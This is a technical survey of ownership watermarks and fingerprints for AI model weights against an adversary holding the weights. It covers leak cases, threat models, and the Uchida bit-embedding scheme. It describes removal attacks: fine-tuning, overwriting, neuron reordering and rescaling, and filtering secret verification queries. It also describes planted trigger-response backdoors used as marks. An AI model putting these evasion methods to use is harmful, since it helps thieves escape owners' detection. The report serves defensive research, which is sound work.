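# Watermarks and fingerprints for model weights against an adversary who holds the weights

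## Watermarks, fingerprints and the ways model weights are copied

Watermarks and fingerprints for model weights are techniques for showing that one AI model derives from another. A company that finds a model suspiciously similar to its own may want evidence of copying that would persuade an auditor or a court. A watermark is evidence the company planted in its model beforehand, while a fingerprint is evidence it finds in features the model has anyway. Both are difficult mainly because they have to work against an opponent who holds a full copy of the model and can change it at will.

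A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how its layers of arithmetic turn an input into an output. RAND (2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models' weights, reported that the largest models' weights take up terabytes of storage and described them as the combined result of investments in data, computing power and better methods. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the file avoids paying for all of this again and needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and enough computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the file, and RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

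A laboratory's know-how is harder to steal whole than its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a laboratory's methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas model weights are a single digital artefact.

### How weights leave the owner's control

Someone with legitimate access can leak the weights, or an intruder can steal them. A third possibility is that the owner publishes them under a licence with conditions, such as a ban on commercial use or a requirement for attribution, and someone violates those conditions. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) groups leaks and thefts together as unauthorised distribution and treats licence violations separately. The distinction matters in a dispute because a licence violator obtained the weights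 lawfully and did wrong only afterwards. Someone can also copy a model without holding its weights, by training a new model to imitate its outputs. This is called distillation, and the new model contains none of the original weights.

In this report, the owner is the party that trained the protected model. The adversary holds a copy of the weights and wants to use it without anyone proving that the weights were copied. The verifier runs the ownership test, and may be the owner, an auditor or a court's expert. The suspect model is the model the verifier tests.

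In January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the leading public site for sharing AI models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that users noticed the model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark and took prompts in the same format as models from the French company Mistral. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". (Quantisation replaces a model's long numbers with shorter ones so that it runs on cheaper hardware.) Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". He did not say in that statement what the watermark was or whether anyone had used it to trace the leak. By then somebody had already produced an unquantised version. Instead of demanding that the files be taken down,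 Mensch commented that the poster might consider attribution.

In the other case, the weights were public from the start. Two Stanford undergraduates and a third researcher released Llama3-V, a model that reads images as well as text, in late May 2024. Within days, a Hugging Face user, pzc163, opened a discussion thread accusing the project of theft. The user pointed out that Llama3-V's code matched that of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 (MiniCPM for short), an earlier open model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, with the variables renamed. The two models also shared a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, including new special symbols that the MiniCPM team had defined.

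Code and tokenizers are easy to copy without the weights, so these matches did not establish where Llama3-V's weights came from. The MiniCPM team replied in the same thread that Llama3-V's weight file ran correctly on MiniCPM's own code once they had changed the parameter names. They also found that Llama3-V could read Tsinghua bamboo characters, an ancient Chinese script that MiniCPM had learned from scans the team had labelled itself and never released. On 1,000 images of these characters, the two models gave the same answer 87% of the time, while every other pair of models in the comparison had no answers in common. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 that both misread.

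The shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than the shared correct answers, because two models that read a script well will agree whenever both are right. The team's counts leave only 752 images that both models read correctly, so roughly 120 of the matching answers must have been identical errors. ModelBest publicly confirmed the match on June 2, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). The students apologised the next day and announced the model's withdrawal. Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* quotes their admission that "our architecture is very similar", which conceded much less than the tests had shown.

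### Planted evidence and found evidence

MiniCPM's mistakes on the bamboo characters served as a fingerprint. The team found them after the model's release and could use them without altering the model. Nobody had trained it to make those mistakes so that it could be identified later. Other fingerprints come from the weights themselves, when the verifier can read them.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one watermark. The owner scrambles classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens into a long string, appends the word "FINGERPRINT", and trains the model to answer with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set has at most sixty examples, made up of ten such strings and ordinary instructions that keep the model from producing nonsense. Training the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on them took less than a minute on a single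 graphics processor. The owner then releases only the trained version. If a suspect model later answers one of the strings with that word, the owner has evidence of copying, since an unrelated model would be unlikely to do so. Each string is a secret query, meaning an input that only the owner knows and that the protected model answers in a distinctive way.

An owner has to plant a watermark before the model is copied, but can look for a fingerprint after it has leaked. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence*, add that fingerprints help owners who have no right to modify the model, while watermarks tend to give more accurate verification but interfere with training, which can make the model worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, note that comparing fingerprints generally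 gives a probabilistic conclusion. With a watermark, the verifier can check for something the owner chose in advance.

### Names that collide

The hedgehog scheme is a watermark, but its paper, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, deliberately calls it a fingerprint. The paper objects in a footnote that researchers had "abused" the word "watermark". Most work under that name marked the text a model produces, so the paper uses "fingerprint" for marks that protect the model itself. Much of the language-model literature has adopted the same usage. Liu and colleagues found the same mechanism, a trigger with a fixed response, called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another.

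Surveys have tried to settle the terms but disagree. Jiang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues call planted evidence a watermark and found evidence a fingerprint. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that "fingerprint" used to mean only found evidence, but they use it for both kinds, calling planted evidence an "invasive" fingerprint and found evidence an "intrinsic" one. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two terms. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) still uses "fingerprinting" in an older sense, to mean planting a different mark in each customer's copy so that a leaked copy can be traced to that customer. This would be useful to an owner who, like Mistral, gives weights to several early customers.

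Below, "watermark" means a mark planted in a model, and "fingerprint" means an identifying feature found in it. Where a scheme's name conflicts with these definitions, we keep the name and say which kind it is.

Watermarks in generated text are hidden statistical patterns, typically added by nudging the model's choice of words, that let somebody later recognise the text as machine-made. They help to show where a text came from, whereas an ownership test concerns where a model came from. *SEAL* (2025) points out that marking the content does nothing to protect the model. If the owner's software adds the pattern during generation, an adversary with the weights can avoid it by running the model with other software. A text pattern can also be a watermark on the model if it is trained into the weights. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) does this, despite its title,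 so that the copied model itself produces the pattern on certain subjects, and then uses the pattern as proof of ownership.

"White-box" causes a second confusion, because the term is used for access held by different parties. White-box access to a model means being able to read, run and change its weights. Black-box access means being able only to send it inputs and see its outputs, as a customer of an online service does. (Some papers add "grey-box" for partial views, such as the probabilities behind each output.) A "white-box watermark", as Lederer and colleagues use the term, is one that the verifier can read only with access to the suspect model's weights. A "white-box adversary" is an attacker who holds the weights, though the verifier may not have access to them. Jiang and colleagues use "white-box deployment" for cases where a paying customer has the access.

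In practice, a black-box watermark will often face a white-box adversary. Nasery and colleagues study a host who has the weights and runs the model behind an online interface, so the owner must prove ownership through that interface alone. The owner can therefore see much less of the suspect model than the adversary can.

### What an ownership test has to do

Researchers largely agree on which properties a scheme should have, but much less on what to call them. "Reliability", for example, has three different meanings.

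| Requirement | What it means | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Leave utility intact | The protected model does its job as well as before | "Harmlessness" in Xu and colleagues; "fidelity" in Jiang and colleagues |
| Detect copies | The test succeeds on the owner's model and on models made from it | "Effectiveness" in Xu and colleagues; "reliability" in Jiang and colleagues |
| Spare independent models | The test fails on models with no link to the owner's | "Reliability" in Xu and colleagues and Nasery and colleagues |
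| Survive changes | The test still succeeds after someone has modified the copy | "Robustness" in most works; "persistence" for further training in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* |
| Resist false claims | Nobody can make the test succeed on a model they did not make | "Reliability" in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* |

Fingerprints meet the first requirement automatically because they do not change the model. Several authors also require stealth, so that an adversary cannot spot the mark or the secret query. Stealth is partly a condition for the mark's survival, because an adversary who recognises a secret query can refuse to answer it.

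Detecting more copies can mean wrongly flagging more independent models, even with the most obvious test, which calls two models related if the distance between their weights is small. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* used this test to compare Llama 2 7B with fourteen other models of the same architecture and roughly the same size. Three unrelated models lay at average distances between 115 and 145. Ten of the eleven derivatives lay below 94, one of them at 0.687, but the last, Llemma, lay at 189, further away than any of the unrelated models. The paper concludes that direct comparison is not feasible. On these numbers alone that is a little harsh, since a cut-off at 100 would sort thirteen of the fourteen correctly. But the makers of those derivatives were presumably not trying to hide where their models came from. An adversary who is trying can reorder the neurons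 inside a layer, along with their connections, which changes most of the numbers and makes the distance large without changing any of the model's outputs.

"Survive changes" therefore covers two different demands. Ordinary users fine-tune models (train them further on new data), quantise them and merge them with other models for ordinary reasons, and a mark may survive these changes by luck. An adversary who knows how the scheme works will choose the change most likely to break it. Nasery and colleagues complain that evaluations have mostly covered the changes ordinary users make, so a published claim of robustness may mean only that the mark survives some routine fine-tuning.

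Watermarks and fingerprints produce evidence of copying afterwards but do not prevent it. Lederer and colleagues class them as reactive methods, in contrast to access controls that try to make a stolen model useless, and call ownership verification a weak form of protection. The owner must first suspect a particular model and then get some kind of access to it. Mistral's watermark did not keep miqu-1-70b off the internet. People began to suspect Llama3-V after reading its code, and because its developers had published the weights, the MiniCPM team could load and run the model themselves. If the developers had offered it only as an online service, the team could not have run that test, and the bamboo characters would have been their only evidence.

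## What each scheme assumes about the adversary and the verifier

A dispute over copied weights has three steps. First, the owner prepares a model and keeps a secret, such as a set of queries or a list of the weights that carry a watermark. The adversary then receives the weights, changes them in any way it likes, and either publishes the result or runs it behind an online service. Finally, the verifier uses the owner's secret to run the ownership test on the published model or the service. Fingerprinting follows the same steps, except that the owner does not change the model, and the secret, if there is one, is usually the set of inputs on which the verifier will compare the two models.

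The adversary wins if it makes the test fail while keeping the model's utility above some limit. Adi, Baum and colleagues, in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), point out that anyone can remove a watermark by setting every weight to zero, but this also destroys the model. They formalize the contest as a game, and Christ, Gunn and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), define a similar game with the same two winning conditions.

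An adversary rarely has to erase every trace of a mark to make a test fail. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin hide 256 bits in a model's weights and accept the owner's claim if at least 88.29% of them read back correctly, so flipping thirty bits defeats the test. Adding a second watermark does not defeat their scheme, because the owner can show the verifier a version of the model that carries only the owner's mark, while the adversary has no version that carries only its own. For tests that use secret queries, Nasery and colleagues measure the adversary's success by the share of queries that no longer draw the expected answer.

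Researchers set different utility limits. Adi and colleagues require roughly the original accuracy. Nasery and colleagues measure accuracy relative to the original model, averaged over four public benchmarks of instruction-following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia. Zong, Chow and colleagues, in *IPRemover*, ask only for "decent performance". A copy that has lost a tenth of its accuracy could therefore count as a successful theft in one paper and a failed one in another. An average can also mislead, because an adversary who wants a model for customer support may not care if removing the mark ruins its mathematics.

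### Only the key is secret

Security researchers usually assume that the adversary knows everything about a scheme except its key. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed for military ciphers in the nineteenth century. A scheme's design appears in papers and code, and former employees know it, so an owner who relied on keeping it secret would need a new design after every leak. A key is short, and the owner can choose a new one for each model. But a leaked key does more harm here than with a cipher, because the owner cannot replace the key in a stolen copy.

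*Pin It on Anyone* (2026), which attacks watermarks in generated text, calls Kerckhoffs's principle standard in watermarking research. Asokan's slides *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy* list "adaptive adversaries" among the field's sloppy terms and refer the reader to Kerckhoffs, presumably because an adversary who knows the scheme should be the normal case.

The secret key differs from scheme to scheme. *MeMark* (2026) watermarks networks whose units communicate in timed pulses, and its key includes the input that the verifier feeds in, the internal units that the verifier reads and the bits that should appear there. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fingerprint called TrFP, which compares how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer. TrFP keeps only the probe inputs private. Nasery and colleagues assume the adversary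 can run the algorithm that generates secret queries, and they hide only the random choices it used.

A watermark usually stops protecting a model once its key leaks. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) acknowledges that an adversary who knows the trigger, the pattern that marks an input as a secret query, can refuse to answer any input containing it or retrain the model to answer such inputs normally. The paper calls this adversary unrealistic, but an owner may have to reveal the key to use it. Adi and colleagues note that running their test reveals the secret queries, and anyone who learns them can train the model to forget its answers. An owner could plant several sets of queries and use one in each dispute, but planting too many reduces the model's accuracy. As an alternative, they sketch a cryptographic protocol that lets the owner prove, without revealing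 the queries, that the test would succeed.

Some schemes also require the original model to stay secret. Christ and colleagues add small random numbers to the biases in a language model's last layer, the constants that raise or lower each token's score. Anyone who had the original biases could subtract them from the marked ones to get the key. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) likewise requires the unmarked weights to stay strictly confidential. *Pin It on Anyone* instead assumes that the attacker has the unmarked base model, and calls this assumption standard. An owner who publishes an unmarked version of a model and later sells a marked one violates the assumptions of the first two schemes.

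Liu, Shin and Wang give every licensee a differently marked copy, so licensees who pool their copies can average the weights and blur the marks. Their scheme allows for this, but only up to a number of colluding licensees that the owner fixes in advance.

Some papers depart from Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the adversary doesn't know the scheme. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the owner keeps the watermarking algorithm private until the ownership test. Zong and colleagues assume that the adversary does not know which watermark or fingerprint protects the model. Both papers present attacks, so the assumption makes their task harder, because an attack that works without knowledge of the scheme can also be used by someone who knows it. The same assumption would weaken the result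 of a paper proposing a protection, because the protection might fail once someone described it publicly.

### Why surviving fine-tuning is not enough

Adi and colleagues tested their watermark mainly against fine-tuning, which they considered the most likely attack because it is common and takes few resources. They allowed the adversary as many training examples and as many passes through them as the owner had used. They tried four versions: training only the last layer, training all layers, and each of these after resetting the last layer to random values.

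This adversary has plenty of data and computing power but doesn't use what it knows about the watermark. It fine-tunes the model to do better on new examples, which don't include the secret queries, so the training could remove the watermark only by accident. An adversary who has read the paper would train the model specifically to remove the watermark.

Two recent fingerprint papers include such an adversary. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models by how their attention (the mechanism that weights earlier words when predicting the next one) shifts when one word of a prompt changes. It also tests an attacker who knows this, has obtained some of the prompts, and trains the stolen model to suppress the shifts. Tang and colleagues let the attacker train the stolen model directly to lower its similarity score.

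Researchers do not yet usually test fingerprints against attacks designed to defeat them. Zong and colleagues complain that earlier tests used only general-purpose attacks. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting*, built a benchmark of 149 models covering thirteen ways developers adapt models before use. They added only two simple adversarial manipulations and describe deliberate evasion as underexplored.

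A paper can also exclude the dangerous attacks by definition. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adversary who can read and change all the weights and retrain the model to repair any damage, but it considers only attacks that preserve the model's "internal functional backbone representations". Ordinary fine-tuning may well stay within that limit, but an adversary who knew that the watermark depended on those representations would start by disturbing them.

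A watermark or fingerprint that survives fine-tuning is still useful, because many people who misuse a model make as little effort to hide it as Llama3-V's developers did. But surviving fine-tuning only shows that the scheme can detect careless copying, so the owner needs separate evidence that it works against a determined adversary.

### What the adversary has to work with

The papers disagree more about the adversary's data than about any other resource. Yao and colleagues give the adversary the owner's original training data. Yan and colleagues assume the adversary would rather avoid using any real data. Zong and colleagues allow no real data, and their adversary reconstructs training images from the stolen model.

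The amount of data the adversary has matters a great deal. *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (2021) found that more data of the right kind was enough to remove watermarks, even without labels, because the adversary could use predicted labels. A watermark that survives only while the adversary is short of data is therefore a poor defence wherever data is easy to collect. Ordinary text is easy to collect, so the assumption that the adversary lacks data looks weak for general language models. It is more plausible for a skill that depends on private data, such as MiniCPM's reading of bamboo characters.

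Nasery and colleagues assume that the adversary has no second model of similar quality, because such a model could reword every answer before it left the server, and a test that looks for an exact phrase would then fail. They add that an adversary who owned an equally good model would have no reason to steal one. This assumption may underestimate the adversary, however, because rewording a good answer is easier than producing it, and a weaker model might do it well enough. Shao and colleagues cite work in which an auxiliary language model paraphrases outputs to disguise which model wrote them. An adversary with a somewhat weaker model could also use it to answer only the strange-looking inputs, which would evade some secret queries with little effect on ordinary users. Experiments are needed to measure how much utility these tricks would sacrifice.

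An adversary who holds the weights also chooses the software that runs them, so any protection in the owner's serving code is useless. Liu, Shin and Wang reject an earlier scheme for this reason. Zong and colleagues did not test their attack on DAWN, a watermark that returns deliberately wrong answers to certain inputs, because DAWN is a separate component that the adversary can delete.

An adversary who controls the serving software can inspect every incoming query, block suspicious ones and alter answers before returning them, all without changing the weights. Nasery and colleagues build their threat model around such a host. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which trains a model to organise its answers on one subject in a recognisable way, does not assume that the adversary can interfere with the verification procedure. But its verifier sees only text outputs, and if the adversary hosts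 the suspect model, every test question passes through the adversary's server. This makes it hard to distinguish running the service from interfering with the test.

### What the verifier can see and whom the parties trust

A verifier with white-box access can remove anything the adversary has added around the model. Zong and colleagues dismiss an earlier attack that altered inputs before they reached the model, because a verifier could find and remove the extra module. A verifier with only black-box access can't do this, so the same attack can still work against it.

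Shao and colleagues expect the verifier to have white-box access to published models but only black-box access to online services, including those that run a stolen model. Several authors expect the verifier to obtain the weights behind such services through the law. Yan and colleagues describe an owner who gathers evidence through queries and then obtains the weights with the help of law enforcement. Liu, Shin and Wang mention court-ordered disclosure and purchases on the grey market, and call obtaining weights common practice in commercial copyright disputes. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), whose method *SELF* computes a fingerprint from a model's attention weights, argue that forensic proof requires white-box access and that this requirement is not a limitation of their method. Their verifier holds both models only during the investigation.

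If the verifier never gets the weights, none of these schemes can run its main test, however robust the mark is. Liu, Shin and Wang provide a fallback test on output probabilities for this case. Even if the verifier obtains weights from the suspect, they could belong to a different model from the one behind the suspect's service, so the verifier would have to compare the two.

A verifier who receives the right weights may still be unable to run the test. Yan and colleagues observe that published procedures for reading watermarks from weights assume the suspect model has kept its structure. An adversary can break that assumption by adding neurons that have no effect on the output.

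Many schemes also need a party that both sides trust. In the scheme by Yao and colleagues, this party runs the whole test, and in *FreeMark* (2024) it also stores the owner's secret keys. The scheme by Adi and colleagues needs an honest judge because the test exposes the secret queries. If the judge leaks them, the adversary can remove the watermark, and the owner may have no evidence left for the next dispute.

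The claimant may also be dishonest. *MeMark* notes that a claimant who can read a model's internal states can choose a key that already matches them. Owners usually guard against this by committing to their keys early, publishing a sealed version that they can open later but cannot change. Adi and colleagues suggest publishing these commitments on a time-stamped public bulletin board. Asokan describes timestamps as the only defence against malicious accusers in earlier work, and thinks that giving judges more to do would create new problems. A judge who generated every watermark would become a bottleneck, and checking that each owner had generated theirs properly would take a lot of work.

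### Eight threat models compared

A threat model is a paper's statement of what its adversary and verifier can do. In the table below, Yan and colleagues, Zong and colleagues, and Nasery and colleagues propose attacks. Christ and colleagues and Yao and colleagues propose watermarks, and the other three papers propose fingerprints.

| Work | What the adversary has | What the adversary lacks | What the verifier has |
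|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | A full illegal copy of the weights | Knowledge of the watermarking algorithm; willingness to pay for heavy retraining; preferably uses no data | Black-box access at first, then white-box access through law enforcement |
| Zong and colleagues | A full local copy | Any existing data; knowledge of which protection the owner used | Left open |
| Christ and colleagues | The marked weights and the code | The key; certainty about the original model | The key, with either white-box access and the original weights, or about 300 tokens of output |
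| Nasery and colleagues | The weights, the public protocol and control of the service | The random choices behind the secret queries; another model of equal quality | Black-box access only |
| Zhang and colleagues, *SELF* | A copy from a release, leak or licence, which it may fine-tune, prune, quantise or rewrite | Left open | A trusted third party with temporary white-box access to both models, who does not know which attack the adversary used |
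| Zhang and colleagues, *AttnDiff* | The weights, with freedom to transform them; in one test, the procedure and some of the prompts | In that test, the rest of the prompts | The original model and white-box access to the suspect model |
| Yao and colleagues | The weights, the original training data and the location of the marked layers | Large computing resources; the key | A fully trusted third party with white-box access |
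| Tang and colleagues | The weights and the fingerprinting algorithm, with freedom to train against it | The private probe inputs | The original model and the suspect model's internal states |

These differences limit how far one paper's results apply to another's setting. If the verifier has the same access, an attack that works for a poorly equipped adversary also works for a better equipped one. A defence that holds against the better equipped adversary also holds against the poorly equipped one, but the reverse may not be true. Even if Yao and colleagues' watermark holds against an adversary with little computing power, it may not hold against one with a large cluster.

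In five of the table's eight rows, the verifier eventually reads the suspect model's weights or internal states. Only Nasery and colleagues' adversary explicitly controls the service through which the test takes place. The three fingerprint papers in the table are therefore of little use to an owner who suspects an online service but cannot access the weights behind it. Christ and colleagues offer such an owner a test that needs only text, but when they prove that an adversary cannot remove the mark from the text, they assume that the adversary changes only the last layer's biases.

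### An adversary who could train the model alone

Every threat model has to limit the adversary, because no watermark or fingerprint can hold against an unlimited one. An adversary with the data, computing power and skill to train an equally good model can discard the stolen weights, train its own model and present that instead. A sound ownership test fails on every independent model, so it must fail on this one, and the model is as useful as the original. The adversary has then met both winning conditions without studying the protection. Adi and colleagues and Christ and colleagues both make this argument before proving anything about their own schemes.

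Adi and colleagues limit the adversary's time. They define a watermark as hard to remove if anyone who could remove it within a certain time could also have produced an equally accurate model in that time from any starting point, so that having the stolen weights was no help. They mention limiting access to correctly labelled data as an alternative. Christ and colleagues limit the adversary's knowledge by assuming that it remains uncertain about what the ideal, unmarked model looks like.

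Many authors reply that the unlimited adversary does not matter, because someone who can train an equally good model has no reason to steal one. Zong and colleagues make this argument about data, and Yao and colleagues make it about computing power. Liu, Shin and Wang say such an adversary would have "no economic incentive" to steal, since training an equivalent model would cost at least as much as legitimate development. The argument is sound in the extreme case, where the adversary throws the stolen weights away and so has taken nothing from the owner that a test should detect.

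The reply is much weaker for the adversaries in between, starting with those who could afford to train a model but would rather not. Yao and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $40 million. If removing a watermark cost a tenth as much as training, the thief would save about $36 million by stealing, however rich it was. The saving depends on the cost of removal compared with the cost of training, and removal can cost far less. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking* (2019) concluded that someone with a marked model could remove this kind of watermark with significantly less effort than training a new one. The argument also implies that any watermark can at best make stealing as expensive as training.

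Training a model also takes time, and a company may fall behind its competitors while it waits. A stolen model is usable on the day of the theft, so a company able to train its own could still have a strong motive to steal one.

An adversary may also have only some of the resources that training requires. Yao and colleagues assume an adversary with all the original data but little computing power. Zong and colleagues assume one with no data but enough computing power to train a new model on images reconstructed from the stolen one. Both papers defend their assumption by arguing that a better equipped adversary would not need to steal. That argument shows that a thief probably lacks some resource, but not which one, so it does not justify a scheme that depends on a particular shortage.

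Experiments often use models so cheap to train that hardly anyone would risk a lawsuit by stealing one. *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* reports that training ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, from scratch on 1.28 million images took about 100 hours and cost $43. Yao and colleagues motivate their work with the price of GPT-4 but run their experiments on image classifiers and two versions of the much smaller GPT-2. Small models can still show how the cost of removal compares with the cost of training, but the result may differ for a model that costs millions of times as much.

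The reply also assumes that the adversary set out to steal, but a licence violator may not have. A large company with its own data and computing clusters could easily breach a public model's licence simply because the model was already available and worked.

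## Watermarks written into the weights, and rewritings that scramble them

The oldest watermarks for neural networks are strings of bits hidden in the weights. A verifier needs white-box access to the suspect model to read one, but the string is so long that an unrelated model is very unlikely to match it by chance. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) published what they believed was the first such scheme, and many later ones are variations on it.

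### The first scheme

The owner chooses a layer of the network and a message of, for example, 256 bits. Uchida and colleagues worked with image classifiers, whose layers consist of filters (small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture). They average the chosen layer's filters and write the result as a list of M numbers, w. The owner also chooses a secret matrix X of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the message and one column for each number in w.

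To read bit j, the verifier multiplies each number in row j of X by the corresponding number in w and adds up the products:

s_j = X_j1·w_1 + X_j2·w_2 + … + X_jM·w_M

The bit is 1 if s_j is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. In an unmarked network, the signs of these sums are unrelated to the message, so about half the bits come out wrong (Uchida and colleagues measured 53.1%).

The owner gets the right signs by changing how the network trains. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the network makes many mistakes. The owner adds a second loss, E_R, for the watermark:

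total loss = E₀ + λ·E_R

E_R = −Σ_j [b_j·log y_j + (1 − b_j)·log(1 − y_j)], where y_j = 1/(1 + e^(−s_j))

Here E₀ is the ordinary loss, b_j is the bit the owner wants to embed, and λ (0.01 in the experiments) sets how much the watermark counts. The formula for y_j maps the sum s_j to a number between 0 and 1. If b_j is 1 but s_j is well below zero, then y_j is close to 0 and −log y_j is large, so the next training step pushes w in a direction that raises s_j. If b_j is 0, the step pushes w in a direction that lowers s_j. A large network can perform about equally well with many different weights, and the extra loss steers training towards weights that also encode the message.

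On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the unmarked network misclassified 8.04% of the test images and the marked one 7.97%. Adding the watermark by editing the weights after training worked much worse. An edit strong enough to embed all 256 bits correctly raised the error to 10.57%, and a weaker one left 32.4% of the bits wrong.

The message survived fine-tuning with no wrong bits, even when the network had first been trained on a different set of photographs. It also survived pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. All the bits were still right with 65% of the layer's weights pruned, and only two were wrong with 80% pruned. Pruning does little damage because each bit depends on a weighted sum over all of w, and the smallest weights contribute least to it.

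### What later schemes changed

DeepSigns (2019) moved the message from the weights to the activations, the numbers a layer outputs when the network runs. As Yan and colleagues describe it, the owner picks certain inputs and trains the network so that a secret matrix turns the average activations for those inputs into the message. RIGA (2019) kept the message in the weights but replaced the matrix X with a small neural network trained to read it, which allows longer messages.

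Passport layers tie the message to the network's accuracy. A passport is a secret set of numbers. The network combines it with the preceding layer's weights to compute the factors that scale its activations, and the signs of those factors encode the message. The network should work properly only with the right passport, so an adversary cannot easily invent one. In DeepIPR, one of the earliest such schemes, the owner trains the network to work with either of two sets of passports, distributes it with the public set and keeps the private set for the ownership test.

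In all of these schemes, the verifier still reads particular numbers from particular places in a layer of a particular size.

### Overwriting

Uchida and colleagues left two threats for later work. One was overwriting, in which the adversary embeds its own message, damaging the owner's. In their preliminary tests, a second 256-bit message flipped 30.9% of the owner's bits when w had 576 numbers, 8.6% when it had 1,152 and 0.4% when it had 2,304. Larger layers presumably have room for both messages.

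Whether a watermark with 30.9% of its bits wrong counts as removed depends on the threshold. It survived by the standard of Yan and colleagues, who count this scheme's watermark as removed once more than 43.86% of the bits are wrong, but not by that of Yao and colleagues, who accept only error rates below 12% for their own scheme. If each bit read from an unrelated model were a fair coin toss, the chance of getting at least 177 of 256 right would be below one in a billion, so even the damaged message was good evidence of copying. A stricter limit makes more sense where a dishonest claimant could try many keys until one fit.

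NeuralMark, a scheme by Yao and colleagues, counters overwriting by putting different owners' messages on different sets of weights. The owner uses a hash function to turn a secret key into a string of bits. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the key, which also helps against forged watermarks. The string is both the message and a filter that selects the weights to carry it. An adversary with a different key gets a different string and so marks a different set of weights. If, for illustration, a filter simply kept the weights lined up with the 1s in its string, each filter would keep about half the weights, and only about a quarter of all the weights would be in both sets.

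Overwriting requires more from the adversary than the attacks described below, because the adversary has to know how the scheme works and train the network again, which takes data and computing power. NeuralMark's tests against overwriting therefore involve an adaptive attack, though its own designers chose that attack.

### Many sets of weights for one function

The other threat was that an adversary might restructure the network. A technique called network morphism could already turn a trained network into one with a different architecture that computes the same function. Uchida and colleagues warned that this could make their watermark impossible to detect, but they did not test the attack.

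An adversary can rewrite a network's weights in many ways without changing its shape or its output. A neuron in a typical network multiplies each input by an incoming weight, adds the results, and passes the total through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer multiplies the neuron's output by an outgoing weight and adds it to the results from the other neurons. The order of addition doesn't matter, so the adversary can reorder the neurons in a layer as long as each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10^89 possible orders.

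The adversary can also rescale a neuron. For any positive number c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the output. Reordering and rescaling are both function-preserving rewritings, meaning changes to the weights or layers that leave every output the same.

Take a network with one input x, two neurons and the output

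y = 2·ReLU(3x) + 5·ReLU(x)

The incoming weights are w = (3, 1), and the secret matrix X has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The first row gives 3 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so the first bit is 1. The second gives −3 + 2 = −1, so the second bit is 0, and the message is 10. The table shows what happens when the adversary rewrites the network.

| Rewriting | Network | Incoming weights | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
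| None | 2·ReLU(3x) + 5·ReLU(x) | (3, 1) | 10 |
| Swap the neurons | 5·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(3x) | (1, 3) | 01 |
| Halve the first neuron's incoming weight and double its outgoing weight | 4·ReLU(1.5x) + 5·ReLU(x) | (1.5, 1) | 11 |
| Split the second neuron in two | 2·ReLU(3x) + 3·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x) | (3, 1, 1) | Unreadable, since X has only two columns |

All four networks give the same y for every x. The message 10 records only that the first incoming weight is more than twice the second, and the network's behaviour does not depend on the order of the neurons or the size of their incoming weights.

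The example leaves out the averaging step, which Uchida and colleagues included because the order of filters is arbitrary. Averaging makes the order of the marked layer's own filters irrelevant. But each filter has a slice of weights for every output of the previous layer, so reordering those outputs rearranges the numbers in w and changes the message, as in the example.

### Three attacks that need only the weights

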